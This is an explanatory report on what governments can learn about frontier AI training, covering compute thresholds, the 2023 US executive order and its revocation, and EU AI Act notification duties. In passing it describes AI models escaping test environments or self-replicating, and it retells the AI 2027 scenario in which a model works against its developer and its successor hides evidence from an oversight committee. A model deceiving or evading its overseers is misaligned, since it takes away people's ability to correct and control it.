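# What governments can know about frontier AI training: reporting requirements and incident disclosure

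## What a government can know about AI training, and how it finds out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, the developers, train and test these models, and often use them internally before anyone outside has seen them. Governments care about this period because a model may already be able to break into computer systems, or may ignore its instructions, before it is released to customers. Most of what officials know about the period comes from the developers. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several US states have introduced requirements to report on it, and the incidents of 2026 tested how well those requirements work.

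### What happens in a training run

Training starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on scored tasks, such as programming problems. Staff save copies of the model during training and can test them, so a developer may know a good deal about a model long before the run ends.

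A frontier training run takes months. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend they would reach nine months around 2027, and Epoch sees economic reasons not to train for longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the company that owns a data centre is often not the developer using it.

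Outsiders can see very little of a training run, including whether one is under way. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips can train a frontier model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. For Google DeepMind, even the total is unclear. Epoch estimates it at the equivalent of about 1 million to about 2.5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), a wide range because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Public lists of models are late and can be incomplete. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that a model enters Epoch's database only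 once the public knows of it, some time after the training, so a model that a developer never reveals is never included.

Outsiders can judge what a model can do only when they get to use it, and even then imperfectly. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, often miss important abilities. Internal use is even harder for outsiders to detect. A developer can have a new model writing its code and running its experiments for months without customers noticing. Outsiders may not learn of failures either. If a model gets around its restrictions during a test, or an intruder copies files, the developer's staff are usually the first to know, and they decide whom to tell unless a law requires them to report it.

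### How large a run is

Size is the one fact that officials can put a number on, which is why so many reporting rules start from it. The measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. Running the network forward to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. The formula matches published figures closely. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP; the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23.

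Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts its pre-training data at about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same formula gives that figure with 15.6 trillion tokens. Both figures are well above the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

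To pass 10^26 with the same 405 billion parameters, Meta would have needed about 41.2 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters would pass it with 17 trillion tokens (1.02 × 10^26). That run would take 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of its peak. Those chips would be less than 6% of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, so by 2026 a large developer could do a run of this size with a small share of its computing capacity.

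Such runs have also become more common. The first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a conservative estimate of 10 and an aggressive estimate of 80.

For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those parameters. The formula also leaves out post-training on scored tasks, which can be a large part of the work. A bigger difficulty for a government is that N and D are often trade secrets. Where a developer publishes neither, Epoch AI works from the hardware and the length of the run if it can, and otherwise infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese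 model, was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU line, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch could say only that training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the US line. Epoch's list from around mid-2025 had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out.

### Visibility as a part of state capacity

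Visibility means what a government knows, or can find out in time to use, about AI training and the behaviour of models in development. So an accurate account of a training run that reaches officials a year after the model's release adds nothing to visibility during the run.

Before the current laws existed, Whittlestone and Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information about it, and that convening experts whenever a problem arose was too slow. (Clark worked at Anthropic, Whittlestone at the University of Cambridge.) They wanted governments to measure AI continuously with their own staff, as they measure inflation or road traffic. This would include an early-warning system in which officials watched where developers were using large amounts of compute, since a language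 model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the compute used to develop it. Without such monitoring, they predicted, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen, and surprised lawmakers would write hurried laws. Later reporting laws go further than their proposal, which said in a footnote that governments would normally look only at what an ordinary customer could see and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. That limit would leave out almost everything that happens before release, though they did allow that companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats.

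Political scientists call the broader idea "information capacity". *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) measures it for 85 states from 1789 onward with an index based on whether a state has a regular census, civil registers, population registers, a statistical agency and statistical yearbooks. The paper follows *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) in defining state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it wants. Information, like money and staff, is a resource that strengthens this link, and scholars can measure it separately. Extensions of the right to vote were associated with higher information capacity, while increases in political competition were not, and research on states' capacity to tax had found a different pattern. So a state can be strong in one resource and weak in another.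 The analogy with AI is loose, because a state can count its people with its own enumerators but cannot count training runs that way. It does hold in one respect, which an earlier draft of the paper (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016) stressed: a modern census rests on a legal duty to answer, and it gave national governments facts that only local authorities had held before.

A government can easily have information about a dangerous model without the authority to act on it, or the authority without the information. In March 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that its forthcoming model, Mythos, would make massive cyberattacks more likely that year; Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026) relays the story. Such a warning can leave officials well informed about a model before its release,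 but it gives them no authority to delay that release. Conversely, a legislature might let a minister halt any dangerous training run but not require developers to report their runs, so the minister would not know which run to stop. *The Closing Window* describes this second situation when it warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

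### Six routes by which information arrives

Information about training can reach a government in six ways, which differ mainly in who has to make the first move.

| Route | Who starts it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The developer | A plan to train or release a model |
| Periodic report | The developer | A date in the calendar |
| Incident report | The developer | An event in which something went wrong |
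| Information request | An authority | A suspicion, or a routine inquiry, followed by a formal demand for documents or answers |
| Whistleblower | An employee, acting without the company's consent | A personal judgement that officials or the public ought to know |
| Independent observation | Officials or outside researchers | Their own decision to look, using evidence such as chip sales, power use or tests of released models |

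Each route has limits. Advance notice tied to compute can reveal a training run before it begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Periodic reports can cover test results and internal use, but with a delay. An incident report depends on the developer noticing the incident and recognising it as one. An information request can obtain almost any fact if officials know enough to ask for it, so it works best after another route has turned something up. A whistleblower can supply what the developer left out, but a government cannot plan on having one. Independent observation does not depend on the developer's honesty, but it reveals least about how an unreleased model behaves.

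That is a good argument for having several, and proposals usually do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project to build AI with general human-level abilities, calls for reports at regular intervals, at set levels of compute, and whenever staff detect a worrying capability. It also includes emergency channels and protection for whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* proposes less as a minimum, with mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protection for employees who speak up.

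The effect of how a government learns about AI training is easiest to see in fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about an invented US developer, OpenBrain, in which some parts of government know much more than others. Early in 2027 OpenBrain keeps a powerful model in-house, and about 50 federal officials know its full capabilities. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the model. A note in *AI 2027* says Congress cannot stop the company partly because it is "too out of the loop". Then a whistleblower gives the press a memo saying that the newest model may be working against its makers. Congress sends subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The story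 then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, whose successor makes sure that the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and gets proof of the deception within weeks. The committee has the same information in both endings when it votes, so that information alone does not determine the outcome. But the vote would not have happened without the leak, and the endings diverge further depending on who can examine the model afterwards. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's own scenarios, cannot show this for Britain because they leave out any UK policy intervention so that officials can test policies against them.

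### Four questions for every reporting rule

The laws and incidents of 2023 to 2026 differ in vocabulary and in detail. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What triggers a report?** It may be an amount of compute, a date, an event or a test result. Definitions decide a great deal here, as the fictional London found with the word "deployment". So does the choice of who judges that the trigger has occurred, which is often the developer.

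2. **What must the report contain?** A compute figure gives officials the size of a run and only a rough hint of what the model can do. Test results, a description of internal use or an account of a failure bring them much closer to its behaviour.

3. **When is it due?** The run of 10^26 FLOP worked out above lasts 29 days, so it could begin and end between two quarterly reports. If the duty arises only at release, the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

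4. **Who can check it?** An outside estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two could expose a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute. It could not settle a dispute over a run close to a threshold, and it would be no help with an incident inside the company. For those, an authority needs access to records or staff, or else it has to take the developer's word, with the limits that outside reviewers of such reports have since documented.

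## The 2023 US executive order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also told the Secretary of Commerce to require private developers to report on frontier training, including planned runs, and to require owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The Commerce Department carried out one survey and drafted a permanent rule, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

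### What developers had to report

The duties in section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, as in next-token prediction). It had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards, such as training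 to refuse dangerous requests.

Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks, which complicates a duty to report training plans. The compute thresholds in section 4.2(b) avoided this problem. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, noted that the thresholds do not mention dual-use foundation models, probably because any model above a threshold automatically counted as one.

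Developers had to report on three subjects. The first was "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing these models, including the physical and digital security of the training process. Reporting planned activities was advance notice in the sense used in the previous section, but the order set no lead time and did not require details such as a start date or the model's purpose.

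They also had to report who owned the model's weights (the parameters described earlier), who possessed them, and how the weights were protected. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, because a developer that rents its computing may keep its weights in another company's data centre.

Finally, developers had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance on such testing. Until then, developers had to include results of any testing they had done on four topics:

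- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

The interim list was narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model. It left out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception of human overseers. It also covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so until NIST issued its guidance, a developer that had not tested its model for a danger had no result to report.

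The lack of prompt incident reporting was a larger omission. Section 4.2(a) did not require a developer to tell the government within days if an intruder stole a model's weights or a model got out of its test environment. A theft might have come up in the next report on who possessed the weights. The order also did not mention internal use, so officials could have known that a model existed and how it had done in tests without learning what work the developer had given it.

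### Clusters, and how the thresholds fit together

A computing cluster is a set of machines connected closely enough to work on one job. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large one had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to cloud companies that never train a frontier model, which was useful because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. If a cloud company reported a new cluster and no developer reported a plan to train on one, officials would have a reason to ask questions. But section 4.2(a) did not require the owner to say who was using the cluster. (Separate provisions, on foreign cloud customers, come up later.)

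Commerce could set its own technical conditions for all these duties. Until it did so, the order applied three interim thresholds:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, with the machines in a single data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second.

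The cluster threshold is easier to understand as a training time. At full speed, a cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of that maximum, the same training run takes 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days.

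The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on which speed figure one uses. Morrison Foerster put it at around 50,000 H100s, using Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and developers do not normally train frontier models that way. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so the threshold is about 101,000 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 would fall about 1% short.

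The two thresholds left a gap for developers willing to train on a smaller cluster for longer. A cluster half the reportable size, at 40% use, could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days, which is not long for a frontier training run. Nobody would have had to report the cluster, so the government would have depended entirely on the developer to report the model. Cluster reports would have been almost no help for biological models, because about 1,000 H100s, a hundredth of the cluster threshold, could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in roughly three days. Officials presumably set that threshold so low because a narrow model trained on genetic data can become useful or dangerous with much less compute than a general one.

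Morrison Foerster cited a *Time* report that the administration had set the general threshold to exclude existing models but probably include the next generation. The threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, from 2020. The firm also expected some companies to build models and clusters just under the reporting thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fit US export limits.

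### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies by executive order, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, after the Korean War began, to give the executive branch powers over defence production.

The relevant power is in section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Earlier presidents and officials had delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regularly uses it to survey industries.

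The government had the formal power to check developers' reports through inspections and sworn testimony, which are among the strongest ways to do so. But neither the order nor the later draft rule set up a programme of inspections.

Whether the Act covered AI reports at all was open to argument. Its definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Morrison Foerster called it an open question whether compulsory disclosures about AI models fell within that. The Bureau gave its answer in the proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, the Bureau argued, so the government needed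 to know:

- how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models, or could do so, in case it had to stimulate production
- whether the models were reliable enough for defence products
- whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them
- what adversaries might do with them, so that it could prepare the defence industry.

The argument is strongest on supply, which industrial surveys are meant to study. It is weaker on dangerous capabilities, where the Bureau of Industry and Security said test results on biological weapons would help it decide whether the defence industry needed investment. In public, officials put less weight on supply. In the Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the reports would "help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced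 AI systems". That is a good reason to want the reports, but it sounds more like general oversight of AI than a study of military supply.

Robusto, in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, reports that some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the Act. A broader complaint about the Act predates the AI order and has continued since its revocation. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises presidents of both parties for using the Act as a general economic tool under an ever-wider definition of national defence. In the order's favour, the duty to report was much lighter than a command to produce something, and the Act explicitly mentions industry studies. The order was revoked before any court settled whether this use of the Act was lawful. A simpler weakness of relying on the Act was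 that the next president could end the AI reporting requirements with a signature, because Congress had never enacted them.

### The first survey and the proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the new duty for the Associated Press on 29 January. The Bureau later described the survey as a pilot.

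In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run above the model threshold or acquiring a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

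A developer planning in early April to start a training run in September would list the run in its April notice. If the Bureau sent questions a week later, the answers would arrive by about 22 May, more than three months before training started. But if a developer decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run on 1 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July, about six weeks after the run ended, and the detailed answers might not arrive until mid-August. In 2024 few companies could have found 100,000 spare chips at ten days' notice. By 2026 a run of this size needed only a small share of a large developer's capacity, as the previous section showed, so starting one at short notice had become much more realistic.

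The draft listed the topics the questions had to cover, but not the questions themselves. Three topics came from the order. The fourth was any other information about safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The Federal Register notice attributed this fourth topic to section 4.2(a)(i), but the order's published text has only the first three. The fourth topic would have let officials ask about internal use, a failed test or a theft, though still only after the developer's quarterly notice.

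The Bureau also changed some of the thresholds.

| | Interim conditions in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
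| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 a second, not counting sparsity |

Dropping the single-data-centre condition meant that a company could no longer avoid the reporting requirement by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. But raising the network speed threshold let clusters with links between 100 and 300 gigabits a second go unreported.

A company that had reported once but had nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The reporting duty applied to any US person or organisation, including universities and the foreign branches of US companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that those who failed to report might face compulsory demands for information or criminal prosecution.

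The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

Some public comments asked for more. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller reports on testing, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips to help officials track large clusters. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties. Both were responding to a weakness in the draft, under which the Bureau could tell that a form was incomplete but had no routine way to discover that a completed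 form was wrong.

### What the government received

The Bureau has disclosed little more than that it sent the survey, that answering was mandatory and that some companies completed it. Its notice and press release do not name those companies or describe any answers. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of confidential business information from such surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, and the Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the reports.

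The Bureau's published figures do not suggest that it had a detailed picture of frontier AI training. Eight months after sending a compulsory survey, it still put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. It cited Epoch AI's public research to support its statement that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This is weak evidence, because the Bureau may have known more and kept the survey results out of a public document.

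Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, would have been a good test of the reporting requirement. xAI released it four weeks after the revocation, so much of the training almost certainly took place while the order was in force. If the system was working, xAI should have told Commerce about the run before or during training, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

### The argument over compute as a trigger

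The order's reliance on training compute set off a debate that continued after its revocation. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and so have greater potential for harm. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts because they have to plan their hardware and budget. The measure is a single number that is easy to calculate and that outsiders can at least partly verify. A high threshold also exempts small companies and most researchers.

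At the start of a training run, compute is a better measure than capabilities or user numbers, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter, to decide which models deserved a notification or a closer look. They did not think it could measure risk precisely, so they wanted regulators to base decisions about safeguards on tests and risk assessments. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

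Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Small recent models often beat much larger old ones because developers have found better data and methods. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by training it further on good examples, letting it use tools or giving it more computing time to answer. The relationship between compute and risk is therefore uncertain and keeps changing. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which dangerous abilities would appear at a given scale, so she saw little scientific support for a number like 10^26. She preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

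Much of this disagreement depends on what the law requires once a model exceeds the threshold. If the law imposed expensive safeguards or a ban, Hooker's objections would be very serious, since it would burden harmless models for no good reason. The order required a report. The developer of a harmless model above 10^26 operations would have had to do some paperwork, and an official could have read the test results and moved on. Dangerous models below the threshold are the harder problem for Heim and Koessler, because officials cannot use the threshold as a filter to find them.

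### How 10^26 held up in 2025 and 2026

The threshold worked roughly as its designers expected for finding the largest training runs. Grok-3 passed it about 16 months after the order, and Epoch AI expected many more models to follow. The order would also have helped with borderline cases such as Claude Opus 4, which Epoch could not place above or below the threshold. Anthropic would have had to determine whether the model passed it, and the government would have learned the answer, which outsiders still don't know.

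Developers could also train capable models with far less computation than the order's reporting threshold. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which DeepSeek said performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training computation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold, and the later training added comparatively little. The order could not have bound a Chinese company, but an American developer could have trained a model of the same size without having to report it.

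Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the gap wider. The smaller model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities without having to learn them from scratch. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the same base model. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long and the model went through them three times, the extra training would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, or 0.005% of the threshold. A government might therefore receive aVfull report on the strong model without learning that smaller models had picked up some of its abilities.

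Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, poses a different problem because it is unclear how to count it. The proposed rule included it in the definition of training, but set the reporting trigger at a "training run" above 10^26 operations without specifying whether separate stages had to be added together. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and, months later, 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the order's interim threshold, but under the draft rule the developer could have argued that it had carried out two runs, both below the threshold.

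The attempts also use compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model writes four answers of equal length to each problem and the developer trains it on only one, writing takes about eight operations per parameter for every six spent on training. A developer that counted only the training would report about 43% of the total. The draft rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it did not address whether to include the compute used to write the answers.

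A newer and more capable model can also use less training compute than the one it replaces. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because it had put more of its effort into post-training.

Cheaper computing and better algorithms both change which models a fixed threshold covers. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% use, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour and about $70 million at $1 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed the threshold, including some that are well behind the frontier. Algorithms are also improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of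 five to 14 months. At the central rate, performance that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later. The range is very wide, from a sixfold reduction to an almost 150-fold one, and the estimate comes from models released before the order. Even a sixfold reduction would put models of that ability well below the threshold.

The order did require Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. Updates would have helped, but Commerce would have had to choose between raising the threshold and lowering it. Raising it keeps the number of reports manageable and the focus on the largest runs. Lowering it keeps track of a constant level of capability but produces many more reports. Compute remains the best available trigger for advance notice, because officials have no other measure to use before training starts. However, Hooker's criticism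 is right about the order as a whole, since the order had no second trigger, such as a worrying test result or a serious incident, for models below the threshold.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14110 was the 59th of 78 items on a list that also covered climate policy, immigration and the census. The new order made only general complaints, including one about too much regulation of business, and gave no reason specific to AI.

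Three days after the revocation, the White House explained its reasons in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. The order directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. Agencies had to grant any exemptions they could until those changes were made. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would stifle private innovation.

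The revocation ended the order's requirements for developers to send the government their training plans, security measures and test results, and for cluster owners to report their clusters. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the submission of safety test results and the unfinished rulemaking both halted on 20 January. The Biden administration had never issued a final version of the rule, which left it vulnerable. Robusto explained that a general freeze on new regulations, which Trump ordered the same day, paused the rule until the new administration had reviewed it. He thought it unlikely to survive in its existing form.

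The complaint about burden is hard to support for the reports alone. Commerce estimated that they would take two months of one employee's time per company, which costs very little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. This was the Bureau's own estimate, and it left out risks that may have worried developers more, such as their secrets leaking or reporting leading to stricter rules. But the fact sheet gave no figures. The administration was also objecting to the whole order, which covered far more than reporting. Its stronger argument was that government should not control AI development in this way, and people who accept that principle may object to reporting even when it takes little work.

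Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House official, told IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause safety measures. He added that the technology industry had long argued it could follow good practice voluntarily, and that the country was now running "a live experiment" to find out whether it would. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution saw more continuity, noting that Biden's order broadly resembled Trump's own first-term orders. He did not expect the new administration to want advanced models in the hands of China or other hostile actors. Robusto noted that sixteen leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and that the AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing advanced models, did not depend on the revoked order.

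Voluntary arrangements could replace some of the information, particularly test results, but not the duty to announce a large training run in advance, because companies were now free to keep their plans private.

### What the government could still do

Revoking the order did not change Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which still allowed the executive branch to demand information from companies. Trump's revocation order also stated that it did not affect agencies' legal authority. The Bureau had standing approval for industrial surveys under federal paperwork rules, so the administration could probably have sent developers a new survey without going back to Congress, subject to the same doubts about how far the Act applies to AI. The national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which was the basis for the provisions on foreign cloud customers, also stayed in force, as the White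 House told Congress in March 2025.

Biden's order had required developers to report their training plans. After it was revoked, officials had to decide for themselves when to use section 705, either because they suspected that a training run was coming or because they chose to conduct a survey.

The power to collect information is also temporary. The Defense Production Act has always needed periodic renewal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire with the rest, none of which grants this power. The Act's expiry date of 30 September 2025 passed before Congress extended it in November to 30 January 2026. In December 2025 Congress extended it again, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A bill described in the Service's *The DPA Modernization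 Act of 2026* would extend it by another five years.

By then the Trump administration had found its own uses for the Act in AI. The Act featured in a February 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, covered in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). In September, Trump argued that the Act and existing national security laws already gave the government enough power to deal with threats from AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported his claim, along with experts' warning that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models. The Act was then due to expire in December 2026.

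## Reporting duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union put its reporting duties into legislation, so no single official can end them. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These rules require developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any model above a compute threshold. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

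The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order developers to recall them. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Notice of a large model

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the US order. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, without putting the AI Act through the full legislative process again.

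*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold.

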